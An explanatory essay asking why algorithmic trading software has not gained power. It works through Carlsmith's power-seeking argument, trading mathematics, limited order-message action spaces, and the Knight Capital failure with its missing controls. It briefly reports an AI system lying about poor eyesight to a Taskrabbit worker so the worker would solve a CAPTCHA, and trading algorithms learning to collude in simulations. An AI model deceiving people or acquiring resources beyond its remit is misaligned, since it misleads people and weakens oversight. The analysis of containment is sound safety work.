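# Why algorithmic trading systems handle money without gaining power

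## The question: software that makes money but does not gain power

Algorithmic trading is the use of computer programs to buy and sell shares, bonds, currencies and other financial assets. The programs decide some or all of the details of each order, such as what to trade, when, how much and at what price. In the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled the large majority of trades, as Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill recount in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (2021). Markets for most major types of asset are now almost entirely electronic, and the fastest programs beat their rivals by a few millionths of a second.

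Money helps with almost any goal. It pays for computers, staff, lawyers and political campaigns, and its holder can decide later which of these to buy. Some researchers worry that advanced AI systems will acquire money and other broadly useful resources, whatever their goals, and that people will then be unable to take those resources back. Trading software seems a natural place to look for early signs, since it has handled money directly at superhuman speed for about two decades. Yet nobody has documented a trading program that used its gains to rent itself more computers, hire people or resist a shutdown. All the gains have gone to the programs' owners, who have grown rich. Whether newer AI systems will follow the same pattern depends on why trading programs have not gained power so far.

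### How programs trade

An exchange matches buyers with sellers. Many traders send it limit orders, which are instructions to buy or sell a stated quantity at a stated price or better. The exchange keeps unfilled orders in an order book, which lists buyers' prices (bids) and sellers' prices (offers). Suppose a share's order book has bids for 400 shares at £10.00, and offers of 300 shares at £10.02 and 500 at £10.03. A trader who wants 400 shares at once pays £10.02 for the first 300 and £10.03 for the other 100. This purchase raises the cheapest offer from £10.02 to £10.03. A price movement that a trader causes by trading is called market impact. Liquidity is the volume that someone can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much.

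Most investors reach an exchange through a broker, a firm that places orders for others. In Australia, according to the markets regulator ASIC (2012), only licensed market participants trade on the exchange, and they place orders for small investors, institutions and themselves. A program therefore trades through a firm that is responsible for its orders. Under the Australian rules that ASIC (2025) proposed to revise, an order on a securities market counted as sent with the participant's knowledge, whether a person or a program sent it.

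A market maker posts a bid and an offer at the same time and earns the gap between them, two pence a share in the example above. If news makes the share worth £10.10 and the market maker is slow to update its £10.02 offer, a faster trader can buy at the old price, at the market maker's loss. Economists call this latency arbitrage. Exchanges process messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so one trader gets the trade even when all of them saw the news at the same instant. For example, a price change in Chicago futures on the S&P 500 share index starts a race to trade against outdated quotes in every asset that moves with the index.

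High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading built for such contests. FIA (2015), a trade association for the futures industry, sets out the three features that identify it under EU rules: equipment that cuts delay, such as servers housed next to the exchange's own; programs that start, route or execute individual orders with no human involved; and a high rate of messages during the day. International Banker's *Could High-Frequency Trading Slow Down the Real Economy?* (2026) describes firms competing to buy old NATO radio masts for their microwave links. Firms that trade this way on their own account typically build up profits over the day and return to a neutral position. Ordinary investors use fast programs too. An execution algorithm splits a large order that a person has already decided on into small pieces and spreads them across trading venues, so that other traders do not notice the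 order and trade ahead of it.

Programs do most of the trading in many markets. ASIC estimated in 2025 that algorithmic trading made up about 85% of trading in Australian listed shares, 94% in SPI 200 share index futures and 46% in three-year government bond futures. In the United States, high-frequency firms and market makers that are not banks accounted for close to 45% of share volume in 2025, according to Markets Media's *How U.S. Liquidity Is Being Redefined*. The US market averaged 17.6 billion shares a day that year, worth $1.1 trillion, the exchange operator Cboe reported in its *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026). The message traffic behind the trades is even larger. The New York Stock Exchange has processed more than a trillion messages in a day on three occasions, according to Basar's *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes* (2026).

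The Australian and American shares measure different things. The American figure counts the volume of a particular kind of firm, while "algorithmic" is a much wider category. The EU's markets authority, ESMA, defines an algorithm as any set of computerised rules that autonomously determines at least one parameter of an order, as the law firm CMS explains in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. Under that definition, a pension fund manager who decides to sell a million shares and leaves only the timing to a program has made an algorithmic trade. People can therefore still make many of the important decisions when a high share of trading is automated.

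### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave the worry about AI and power a form definite enough to compare with a trading program. His argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070, and he judges each on the assumption that the ones before it are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
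2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together do more than about a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
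6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to humanity.

Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5% in 2021 and raised it above 10% a year later. He calls these numbers rough and unstable. The question about trading systems does not depend on them, and the definitions matter more here.

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly anything that is useful, in a given environment, to many kinds of agent with many different objectives. Money fits this definition well, and he lists it among the resources that an AI system could find useful, along with computing capacity, infrastructure, skilled labour and social influence. Every profitable trade therefore gives somebody some power, but trading software does not gain power that it holds and can direct itself.

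Carlsmith singles out power-seeking because it makes failures harder to contain. An AI system that does not try to gain or keep power may do a lot of harm, but no more than its existing power allows, and it will not resist when people step in. He imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity to one town and cuts off another. People may suffer badly, but the system does not break into other computers or obstruct the engineers who come to disconnect it. The familiar disasters of automated trading were passive in the same way. Faulty orders nearly bankrupted the broker Knight Capital in 2012, and in the Flash Crash of May 2010 American share indices plunged and quickly rebounded.

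An ordinary trading loss is even further from what worries Carlsmith. If a system tries to make money on the stock market and fails because it misjudged a price, the designers did not intend the result, but the system was pursuing the objective they gave it. Carlsmith uses "misaligned" only for unintended behaviour caused by problems with a system's objectives. He compares the two kinds of failure to an employee who gives a bad presentation and one who steals from the company.

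The three properties in his first premise pick out the systems for which power-seeking would be both likely and dangerous.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that grant significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking, and persuasion or manipulation. The system may consist of many smaller systems working together, but it has to automate the tasks almost fully.

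Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The model represents which actions lead to which outcomes, and the system chooses actions whose outcomes score well by its criteria. Carlsmith counts a system as an agentic planner if this description fits its behavior well enough to predict what it does. The system does not need an explicit formula for its objective, a distant goal, or planning that continues after the task is over. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, qualifies, and Carlsmith thinks some self-driving cars do too. A thermostat does not qualify. Neither does a system that only writes a plan on request, because it does not use the plan to choose its own actions.

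A system has strategic awareness if it plans using a model of the world that is broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the world. Carlsmith suggests that such a system should be able to predict, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it had more computing power and what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. It must also use these predictions in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board, and Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars lack it too. A trading system whose model covers only prices and orders would also seem to lack it.

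Carlsmith's prediction about power applies to systems with all three properties. If such a system behaves in misaligned ways and plans strategically in pursuit of a flawed objective, he expects it by default to seek power in some circumstances, because power would help with the objective and the system can recognise this. This is the instrumental convergence hypothesis. He treats it as an empirical claim that could be false, and he allows that training might produce systems that never consider such plans. The prediction does not cover a program that lacks one of the three properties, so decades of trading software that has not sought power are not in themselves a counterexample.

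### Whether trading is an advanced capability

Carlsmith's list of examples does not include trading, but he names investing, along with stealing and selling goods or services, as a way a power-seeking system might get money. That alone is a fair reason to add trading to the list, and the software's performance strengthens the case.

Aquilina and colleagues measured this performance using the complete message traffic for the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in autumn 2015. Ordinary market records omit messages that fail, such as an attempt to buy at a price that vanished a moment earlier, so researchers can see who won a speed race but not who lost. An average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest hundred companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds, which is too fast for any human trader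 to compete. These races accounted for about a fifth of the trading in those shares.

Small advantages add up at this volume. Robert Mercer, a former co-head of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, said that the firm was right 50.75% of the time and could make billions that way. Carlsmith also set his threshold low to include systems that might not be threatening on their own, and he does not require anything like general human-level intelligence.

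The requirement of nearly full automation is harder to meet. Winning speed races takes microwave links, undersea cables, custom hardware and property beside the exchanges, and Aquilina and colleagues judge that skilled people are perhaps the most important ingredient. A program wins the race, but people spotted the opportunity, paid for the link and will rewrite the program when it stops making money. Execution algorithms automate even less, because the decision to trade comes from outside them.

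It is also doubtful that the automated part confers much power. The average London race was worth about £2, and roughly a fifth of races had lost money one second later. Extrapolating to share markets worldwide, Aquilina and colleagues put the total at stake at around $5 billion a year. The six most active firms won 82% of the races in their London data, so the sum is a large income for a small group of companies, but it would not let its holder dominate a large economy. The estimate leaves out slower strategies, ordinary market making and every market other than shares, so it understates what trading software earns in total, perhaps by a lot. International Banker, citing a *Financial Times* series, calls high-frequency firms the largest force in financial services today.

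A trading system here means the whole chain of software that forecasts prices, chooses positions and sends orders, which is the most generous unit to judge. Whether such a system has a skill that grants power depends largely on how broadly the task is defined. If the task is to send and cancel orders at the right microsecond, programs passed the best humans long ago, but that skill is of little use without capital, a strategy and a connection to the exchange. Running a successful trading firm does bring significant power, as some founders' fortunes show, but people still do much of that work. Carlsmith concedes that his standard is imprecise and that the link between a skill and real-world power shifts as society and technology change. Trading systems are best treated as a borderline case because they are superhuman at one part of an activity that grants power but have not taken over the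 whole activity.

Firms are automating more of the chain, which could change the conclusion that trading systems don't gain power. ESMA (2026) cited the extended use of artificial intelligence in algorithmic trading when it issued guidance to national supervisors in February. Much of this AI turns news, social media posts or satellite data into trading signals, but the final output is still an order.

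### Agents built on language models

An LLM agent is a different kind of trader. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast body of text to produce more text. A developer turns it into an agent by running it in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to write its next command. The agent's abilities depend on its permissions, which are the accounts, tools and funds its owner has given it access to. It can trade if it has a brokerage account, and if it also has a web browser and a means of payment, it can do many things that an order program has no commands for.

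Such a model also starts with a far broader picture of the world. Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that training a system on large collections of internet text seemed a poor way to keep it ignorant of its strategic situation. A model trained on ordinary writing about banks, companies and cloud computing can explain what money buys, but it would count as strategically aware only if it used that knowledge when deciding what to do.

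The careers organisation 80,000 Hours restates the case for concern in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* with three similar traits: long-term goals pursued through complex plans, a good understanding of the system's own situation, and highly advanced capabilities. It says a system with these traits might seek resources such as money and computing power. It also describes how, in early 2023, an AI system hired a worker through the website Taskrabbit to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the system claimed to have poor eyesight. The sums were trivial, but the system had used money to get human help, which a program that can only trade cannot do, however much profit it makes.

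Five candidate barriers stand between a profitable trade and power in the hands of the system that made it:

- The action space, meaning the complete set of things the system is able to do. A program that can only submit, change and cancel orders cannot rent a computer, however much it earns.
- Risk limits, which are caps on order size, position, loss or capital that software or people outside the trading program enforce.
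- Market limits. Large trades move prices against the trader, competitors chase the same opportunities, and an exchange can halt trading.
- Ownership of the profits. The money goes to a firm or its clients, and people decide how to spend it.
- The absence of strategic awareness. A system may have no representation of anything that money could do outside the market.

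## What a trading system sees, chooses and is scored on

A trading decision usually passes through several programs before it reaches an exchange. One program forecasts prices from market data, another uses the forecast to choose how many shares to hold, a third splits the resulting trade into smaller orders, and the last writes each order as a message. Some firms combine two or more of these steps. In every case, people decide what each program receives, what it can output, and which number it should maximize or minimize. According to CMS, ESMA also includes a goal in its definition of a trading strategy, which is decision logic that autonomously pursues a defined trading objective, such as market making or arbitrage.

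The steps are easiest to follow with an imaginary system that trades a single share, currently worth £10.

### From market data to a forecast

The first program receives data feeds. On the American exchange Nasdaq, one feed carries information about all orders entered and executed on the order book. A separate connection, called OUCH, lets a firm send its own orders and receive updates on them, according to Nasdaq's *OUCH 5.0 Order Entry Specification* (2023). The system can therefore track both market activity and its own holdings.

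The forecasting program condenses this stream into features, such as the ratio of purchases to sales or the recent price trend, and outputs a predicted price. The Dutch markets regulator AFM found in 2023 that several firms it supervises used machine learning on a large scale to make these forecasts. Their models relied mainly on the order book and ignored company finances. Data from the latest second or microsecond was the most predictive, and the constantly updated forecast then activated the trading algorithm, according to AFM's summary of the study.

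Designers commonly score a forecasting model on its errors, such as the average squared gap between the price changes it predicted and those that happened. Profit isn't part of the score the model is trained on. Even small improvements are hard to find. In Young Cho, who helps lead machine-learning research at the trading firm Jane Street, compared the task to training a language model on a hundred units of data, of which 99 are garbage and nobody knows which one is useful (*Finding Signal in the Noise*, an episode of the firm's podcast Signals and Threads, 2025). In the same episode, her colleague Ron Minsky added that traders who spot a regularity trade against it until it disappears.

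### Choosing a position

The next program receives the forecast, an estimate of risk and the current holding. It outputs a target holding. The classic way to choose one comes from Harry Markowitz, who in 1952 described investment as a trade-off between expected return and variance. For a single share, the program maximises

qμ − ½γq²σ²

Here q is the number of shares to hold, and a negative q means a short position, in which the trader has sold borrowed shares. The forecast change in the price of one share is μ (mu). The standard deviation σ (sigma) measures the typical size of an unpredictable price move, and its square, σ², is the variance. The last symbol, γ (gamma), is risk aversion, a number that the firm sets. The expression is largest when

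q = μ / (γσ²)

Suppose the model forecasts a rise of 2p over the next day, the standard deviation is 20p and the firm sets γ at 0.0001 per pound. The target is 0.02 / (0.0001 × 0.04), or 5,000 shares. If the standard deviation doubles to 40p, the target falls to 1,250. When the program can choose from many shares, the risk term also includes the correlations between them, so that the program does not bet on the same event many times.

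An accurate forecast can still be useless for trading. Costs, delays, risk and capacity all determine whether a model that did well on past data makes money, as the London trading firm XTX Markets warns applicants in its job advertisement *Quantitative Researcher*. Capacity is the amount of money a strategy can employ before its own trades move prices enough to wipe out its profit.

### Splitting a large order

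A day later the forecast has faded to zero, so the position formula gives a target of zero and the system has to sell its 5,000 shares. Selling them all at once pushes the price down, but if the system sells slowly, the price may fall for other reasons before it finishes.

Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, turned this dilemma into a formula. Earlier work by Bertsimas and Lo had minimised only the expected cost of a trade, and Almgren and Chriss added risk by borrowing Markowitz's trade-off, as *Optimal Trade Execution with Uncertain Volume Target* (2018) recounts. Their trader must sell X shares by a deadline T, divided into intervals of length τ (tau). The program chooses how many shares to sell in each interval. The cost is the value of the whole block at the starting price minus the money that the sales actually bring in. Because prices move randomly,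 this cost has an expected value E and a variance V, and the program minimises

E + λV

As before, λ (lambda) measures risk aversion. E comes from market impact, which Almgren and Chriss divide into temporary and permanent impact. Temporary impact lowers the price only for shares sold in the same interval as the sale that caused it, while permanent impact also lowers the price for all shares sold later. V comes from the shares not yet sold. If x₁ shares remain after the first interval, x₂ after the second and so on, then V = σ²τ(x₁² + x₂² + …), where σ² is now the variance of the price per unit of time.

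The imaginary system can sell in two blocks a quarter of a day apart. In that time the price typically moves by 10p. Each thousand shares in a block lowers the price for the whole block by 0.1p. The example leaves out permanent impact. The firm sets λ at 0.00005, which is the same attitude to risk as before, because λ takes the place of ½γ.

| First block | Second block | Expected cost | Standard deviation of cost | E + λV |
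|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | £25.00 | £0 | 25.00 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | £12.50 | £250 | 15.63 |
| 3,000 | 2,000 | £13.00 | £200 | 15.00 |

Selling in equal blocks has the lowest expected cost. Selling a little faster adds 50p to that cost but cuts the standard deviation by £50, so the program sells 3,000 shares first. Almgren and Chriss proved that a small change to the lowest-cost schedule can always reduce risk much more than it raises expected cost.

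In Almgren and Chriss's basic model, the program can also work out the entire schedule before the first sale, because past price moves carry no information about future ones. They present this as a benchmark and note that an unexpected event can make a new schedule necessary. Real execution programs do use market data, but some leave out important data. One large sell program in the 2010 Flash Crash based its selling rate on trading volume, without regard to price.

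### Caution as a term in a formula

A market maker cannot control which of its quotes other traders accept, so it may buy much more than it sells. It then holds a large inventory that would lose money if the price fell.

Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, worked out how a dealer should adjust its quotes. They first calculate a reservation price, which is the value of a share to this particular dealer, given what it already holds:

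r = s − qγσ²(T − t)

- r is the reservation price.
- s is the mid-price, halfway between the best bid and the best offer in the market.
- q is the dealer's inventory in shares, negative if it is short.
- γ is risk aversion.
- σ² is the variance of the price per unit of time.
- T is the end of the trading period and t is the current time, so T − t is the time left.

If the mid-price is 100, the inventory is 10 shares, γ = 0.01, σ = 2 and half the period is left, the correction is 10 × 0.01 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the reservation price is 99.80. The dealer places its bid and offer at equal distances from 99.80 instead of from 100. With the other settings from Avellaneda and Stoikov's simulations, the gap between the two quotes is about 1.35, which puts the bid at 99.13 and the offer at 100.47. With no inventory, they would be at 99.33 and 100.67. The lower offer attracts more buyers and the lower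 bid attracts fewer sellers, so the inventory tends to shrink.

The correction is another form of the risk penalty in the position formula. It equals the rate at which ½γq²σ²(T − t) increases with the number of shares held, q.

Avellaneda and Stoikov compared this strategy with one that kept the same average gap but always centred its quotes on the mid-price. Over 1,000 simulated sessions with γ = 0.1, the inventory strategy earned slightly less on average, 65.0 against 68.4, but the standard deviation of its profit was about half as large, 6.6 against 12.7. With γ = 1 its average profit fell to 31.4, against 44.0 for the other strategy. The term qγσ²(T − t) produces all of the behaviour that might look like nervousness about large positions, and the firm can remove it by setting γ close to zero.

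The dealer's accumulated wealth does not appear in the formula for the reservation price. Avellaneda and Stoikov chose their measure of satisfaction partly for this reason. A program that has earned ten million therefore quotes the same prices as one that has earned nothing. The score is final at time T, and the model has no later period in which the money could be useful. The program maximises profit but has no way to treat it as a means to anything else.

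The model omits a lot that matters in a real market. *Market Making under a Weakly Consistent Limit Order Book Model* (2019) lists minimum price steps, the queue of orders at each price, order sizes and fees. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) adds delays and the tendency of volatile periods to cluster, and warns that such omissions can distort simulated profits. According to *Performative Market Making* (2025), the dealer's own caution may also move the price it is responding to. A working program has to handle these details of trading, but adding them to the model does not give money a use outside the market.

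### The order message

Whatever the earlier programs calculate, the exchange receives only a message. A new order on Nasdaq's OUCH connection has 14 fields:

| Field | What it can contain |
|---|---|
| Message type | The letter O, for a new order |
| Reference number | A number that rises with each order during the day |
| Side | Buy, sell, or one of two kinds of short sale |
| Quantity | 1 to 999,999 shares |
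| Symbol | Up to eight characters that identify the share |
| Price | A limit price, or a special value that means any price |
| Time in force | How long the order stays open |
| Display | Visible, hidden, or attributable to the firm |
| Capacity | Whether the firm trades for a client or for itself |
| Intermarket sweep | Yes or no, for a kind of order that firms use when trading on several exchanges at once |
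| Cross type | Continuous trading, or an auction such as the opening or closing one |
| Customer order identifier | A label of up to 14 characters |
| Length of options | A number |
| Options | Any of 18 settings, such as a minimum quantity or an expiry time |

The message that enters an order takes up 47 bytes before any optional fields. Seven other kinds of message let a firm replace, modify or cancel an order, cancel many orders at once, turn order entry off or on, and query its account.

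This list covers nearly every action available to a program that trades through the connection. The program cannot transfer cash to another account, hire anyone, buy a computer or change its own code, because no message does any of these things. The field closest to free text is the 14-character label.

These messages can still have large effects. A program that sends thousands of valid orders can move prices, and it can lose a firm's capital within minutes.

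### Small by construction and small by rule

An action space is small by construction if the program cannot express other actions, and small by rule if the program can express them but other software or a person blocks or forbids them.

The quantity field of the Nasdaq message is four bytes long, so it could hold any whole number up to about 4.3 billion, but Nasdaq requires every order to be smaller than a million shares. If a firm tries to replace an existing order with one for a million shares or more, the exchange refuses the replacement and cancels the existing order. Nasdaq has to check each message to enforce this cap, but it doesn't need to check for cash transfers, because the message format has no way to request one.

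Brokers and trading firms add their own, lower caps. ESMA's 2026 guidance covers such checks, which are known as pre-trade controls. These controls fail if someone sets a cap too high, switches off a check or forgets to apply it to a new program, but none of these mistakes can let a program send a type of message that doesn't exist.

A trading system's construction limits only what its decision-making program can output. The software runs on ordinary computers, and a programmer could connect it to a payment system in an afternoon. But if a learned model outputs a target holding and other software turns that number into orders, the model cannot buy a computer by outputting an unusual number. AFM noted in its 2023 study that the algorithms it encountered were limited in the actions they could take.

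An LLM agent with command-line access can give a computer almost any instruction, so most limits on it have to be rules.

### What machine learning changes

Trading firms now rely heavily on machine learning, mainly for forecasting. XTX Markets uses it to forecast the prices of more than 53,000 financial instruments, and trades $250 billion a day on those forecasts. The firm has about 300 employees and more than 25,000 GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks. Over a decade, its models moved from traditional statistics to decision trees and early neural networks, and then to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

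Jane Street has made a similar shift. Cho recalled in the podcast that studies that had taken her a week ten years earlier now took ten minutes, and that deep networks had replaced simple linear regressions in much of her work. The firm also uses language models to extract information from text that might affect prices. On its recruitment page, *Exploring new frontiers in machine learning*, the firm says neural networks drive its trading strategies. In *Machine Learning at HRT*, its competitor Hudson River Trading describes deep learning as core to its own trading.

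Trading firms' spending is better evidence of how advanced they are than what they say when recruiting, because they want to sound advanced and don't publish their strategies. Hudson River Trading signed a multi-billion-dollar agreement with CoreWeave for computing capacity in 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Hudson River Trading Expands Partnership with CoreWeave for Advanced AI Infrastructure*. Jane Street invested $1 billion in CoreWeave and committed another $6 billion to use its services, according to the trade publication eFinancialCareers. People at these firms made these decisions, and the trading programs contributed only by having earned money.

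Noise remains a problem even with the extra computing power. XTX Markets' slide presentation *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Market Making* (2026) warns that a powerful model can learn pure noise and assign high confidence to patterns with no predictive value.

Machine learning can also replace the formulas for choosing actions. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward over time. Researchers had applied the method to selling large orders by 2014, in *A reinforcement learning extension to the Almgren-Chriss model for optimal trade execution*. AFM did not come across it in its 2023 study of Dutch firms, but the Canadian bank RBC was already using it for clients' orders. According to RBC Borealis' *About Aiden*, the bank's system, Aiden, learns how to execute orders from its own experience in the market and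 balances long-term goals against short-term opportunities. RBC still advertised the system in 2026.

One version, Aiden Arrival, takes in more than 300 kinds of data and learns over hundreds of thousands of decisions, within guardrails, according to Crowdfund Insider's *RBC Capital Markets Introduces Aiden Arrival, the Second Algorithm on Aiden Platform* (2022). It aims to trade as close as possible to the arrival price, the market price when the client's order comes in. Almgren and Chriss also measured cost from this price. RBC replaced a formula with a learned strategy, but the client still decides what to trade and how much, the bank decides how the system is scored, and the system acts by sending orders.

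Learning makes a trading system's behaviour harder to foresee because no programmer writes the rule that turns data into orders. Cho said that traders could adjust a simple model's coefficients by hand after an event such as the pandemic because they understood why the model worked. Traders can rarely do this with complex networks. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* lists harmful outcomes from self-learning trading algorithms among the current risks, and in simulated markets such programs have learned to collude without being instructed to. This behaviour is surprising, but it uses only the actions the system was already permitted to take.

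### Is the clever part only a forecaster?

One appealing explanation for why trading systems are harmless is that the intelligent part is a forecaster. It outputs a number and leaves the action to simpler software, so it would have no more opportunity to seek power than a weather model.

This describes many systems fairly well. XTX Markets presents its business as forecasting followed by trading, and the models in the 2023 Dutch study predicted prices and then triggered separate algorithms. But acting on a forecast can also be difficult. Cho said that with good predictions the battle is "only halfway done", because the firm still needs an effective way to use them. *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026), the AFM's survey of 323 Dutch financial institutions, found that firms trading with their own money use AI both to forecast prices and to optimise their trading strategies.

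The explanation fails completely for Aiden because its learned component chooses how to trade, and each choice affects the prices and opportunities it faces later while filling the same order.

Market making is an even clearer counterexample, and it does not require machine learning. The dealer in Avellaneda and Stoikov's model does not predict where the price is going. Its skill is in choosing two quotes based on how each possible trade would change its inventory and its wealth at the final time T. Researchers now use reinforcement learning to train programs for this job, as *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates.

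Even a trading model that only makes forecasts is less detached from the market than a weather model is from the weather. Jane Street's trades affect the data its models learn from, and Hudson River Trading faces rivals who adapt to its behaviour. EU supervision also covers forecasting models. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, ESMA counts a machine-learning model as part of algorithmic trading even if it only influences the details of orders that other software sends.

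Some trading systems choose actions to improve later results. They remain confined to the market because their only actions are orders and they are scored only on the outcome of trades. Aiden's task, for example, ends when the client's order is complete.

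## Knight Capital and the limits placed around a trading program

A program that can only send orders can still nearly destroy its owner. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital took on about $6.65 billion of unwanted share positions in about 45 minutes, which eventually cost it more than $460 million. At the time, Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares.

The faulty program was a router, which passed customers' orders on to exchanges and did not forecast prices or choose positions. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled a case brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

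### How the router failed

Knight's router, SMARS, received a customer's "parent" order and split it into smaller "child" orders for different exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and each child order was for 100, the counter reached 1,000 after ten trades and Power Peg sent no more.

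Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier step in the router's sequence and did not retest Power Peg. As a result, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete. The defect did no harm for seven years because no order activated Power Peg.

In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code so that its customers could take part. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker that accompanied an order. A "yes" sent the order to the exchange's programme if the server had the new code, but started Power Peg if the server still had the old code.

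Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required it.

The first signs of trouble were 97 emails that an internal system sent to a group of staff before the market opened on 1 August, starting at about 8:01 a.m. The emails were about orders meant for early trading, mentioned the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived.

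When trading opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares it had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this to the router.

Knight's engineers searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still held Power Peg, so flagged orders began to activate it there too.

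The defective code processed 212 customer orders and produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. That is about 19,000 trades for each customer order, and about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and was short about $3.15 billion in another 74.

Knight's buying also tended to push prices up and its selling to push them down, so it faced worse prices when it reversed the trades. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

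Knight's share price fell by about three-quarters in two days. That weekend the firm raised around $400 million from investors led by the investment bank Jefferies, and it survived. In July 2013 its parent company merged with GETCO, a high-frequency trading firm.

### What the Market Access Rule required

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of accident. It had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that the rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. Knight was the first firm the SEC charged under the rule, and it paid a $12 million penalty.

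The table compares the requirements in *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) with the SEC's findings about Knight.

| Requirement | Knight in August 2012 |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would take a customer or the whole firm over a pre-set credit or capital limit | No firm-wide limit connected to order entry. Some trading groups had position limits, but these ignored orders still waiting to trade |
| Reject orders with an unsuitable price or size, and apparent duplicates | Checks on orders before they reached the router, but no adequate check on what left it |
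| Meet all legal conditions before an order goes out | Many short sales went out without the required label or any arrangement to borrow the shares |
| Block trading in restricted securities, and limit access to approved people and accounts | No breach alleged |
| Give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades | No breach alleged |
| Keep financial controls under the broker's direct and exclusive control | No breach alleged |
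| Keep a written description of the controls | Incomplete, and inaccurate in places |
| Review the controls every year, with the chief executive certifying that they comply | Reviews did not consider a router malfunction. The certificate said only that Knight had "processes" to comply |

The first two requirements could have stopped the orders. Knight had a price check that capped an order's limit price at 9.5% beyond the best quote in the market. This check did not apply to the 212 orders, because they had arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction. Even for other orders, it would not have caught a large number of trades at ordinary prices. The SEC suggested a simpler test, which was to compare the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. If a customer asks for 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, the next child order is a mistake.

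Knight also had a $2 million position limit on its 33 Account, an internal account for shares that its software could not match to a customer's order. The router exceeded that limit almost at once, but the limit was not connected to any software that could block an order.

Instead, people were supposed to watch positions using a monitoring program called PMON. Senior staff saw the 33 Account growing when the market opened. PMON did not display the account's limit or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly work out where the new ones came from.

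A kill switch would have been the last defence. One of Knight's trading groups had a similar control, which automatically shut down certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. The router had no such control, and Knight's engineers had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

Knight had an earlier, smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its desks used leftover test data to quote prices in the live market. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

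When a customer's program trades through a broker, the broker must have exclusive control of the credit limit, even if the customer writes the program and decides how it trades. The program therefore cannot raise its own limit by changing its settings. The rule allows the broker to let a customer that is itself a registered broker perform some legal checks, but the broker cannot hand over control of the financial limits.

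### What a hard cap would have done

The simplest estimate of a loss is the size of the position multiplied by the average price move against it. Knight's long and short positions totaled $6.65 billion, and it lost about $460 million, or 6.9% of that total. If the positions grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second.

A hard position cap blocks any order that would take the position over a fixed amount. With the same growth rate and the same percentage loss, different caps would have had these effects:

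| Cap on total positions | Time to reach it | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Under 1 second | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $6.9 million |
| $1 billion | Nearly 7 minutes | $69 million |
| No effective cap | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The real positions grew less evenly than this. A smaller position would probably also have lost a smaller percentage, because it would have moved prices less. The $2 million limit applied to one account, and a broker of Knight's size would have needed a much higher limit for the whole firm. But even a billion-dollar cap would have prevented most of the loss.

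A cap has to apply to the right quantity. Knight's gross position, the sum of its long and short positions, was $6.65 billion, but its net position, the difference between them, was only about $350 million. A $1 billion cap on the net position would never have triggered.

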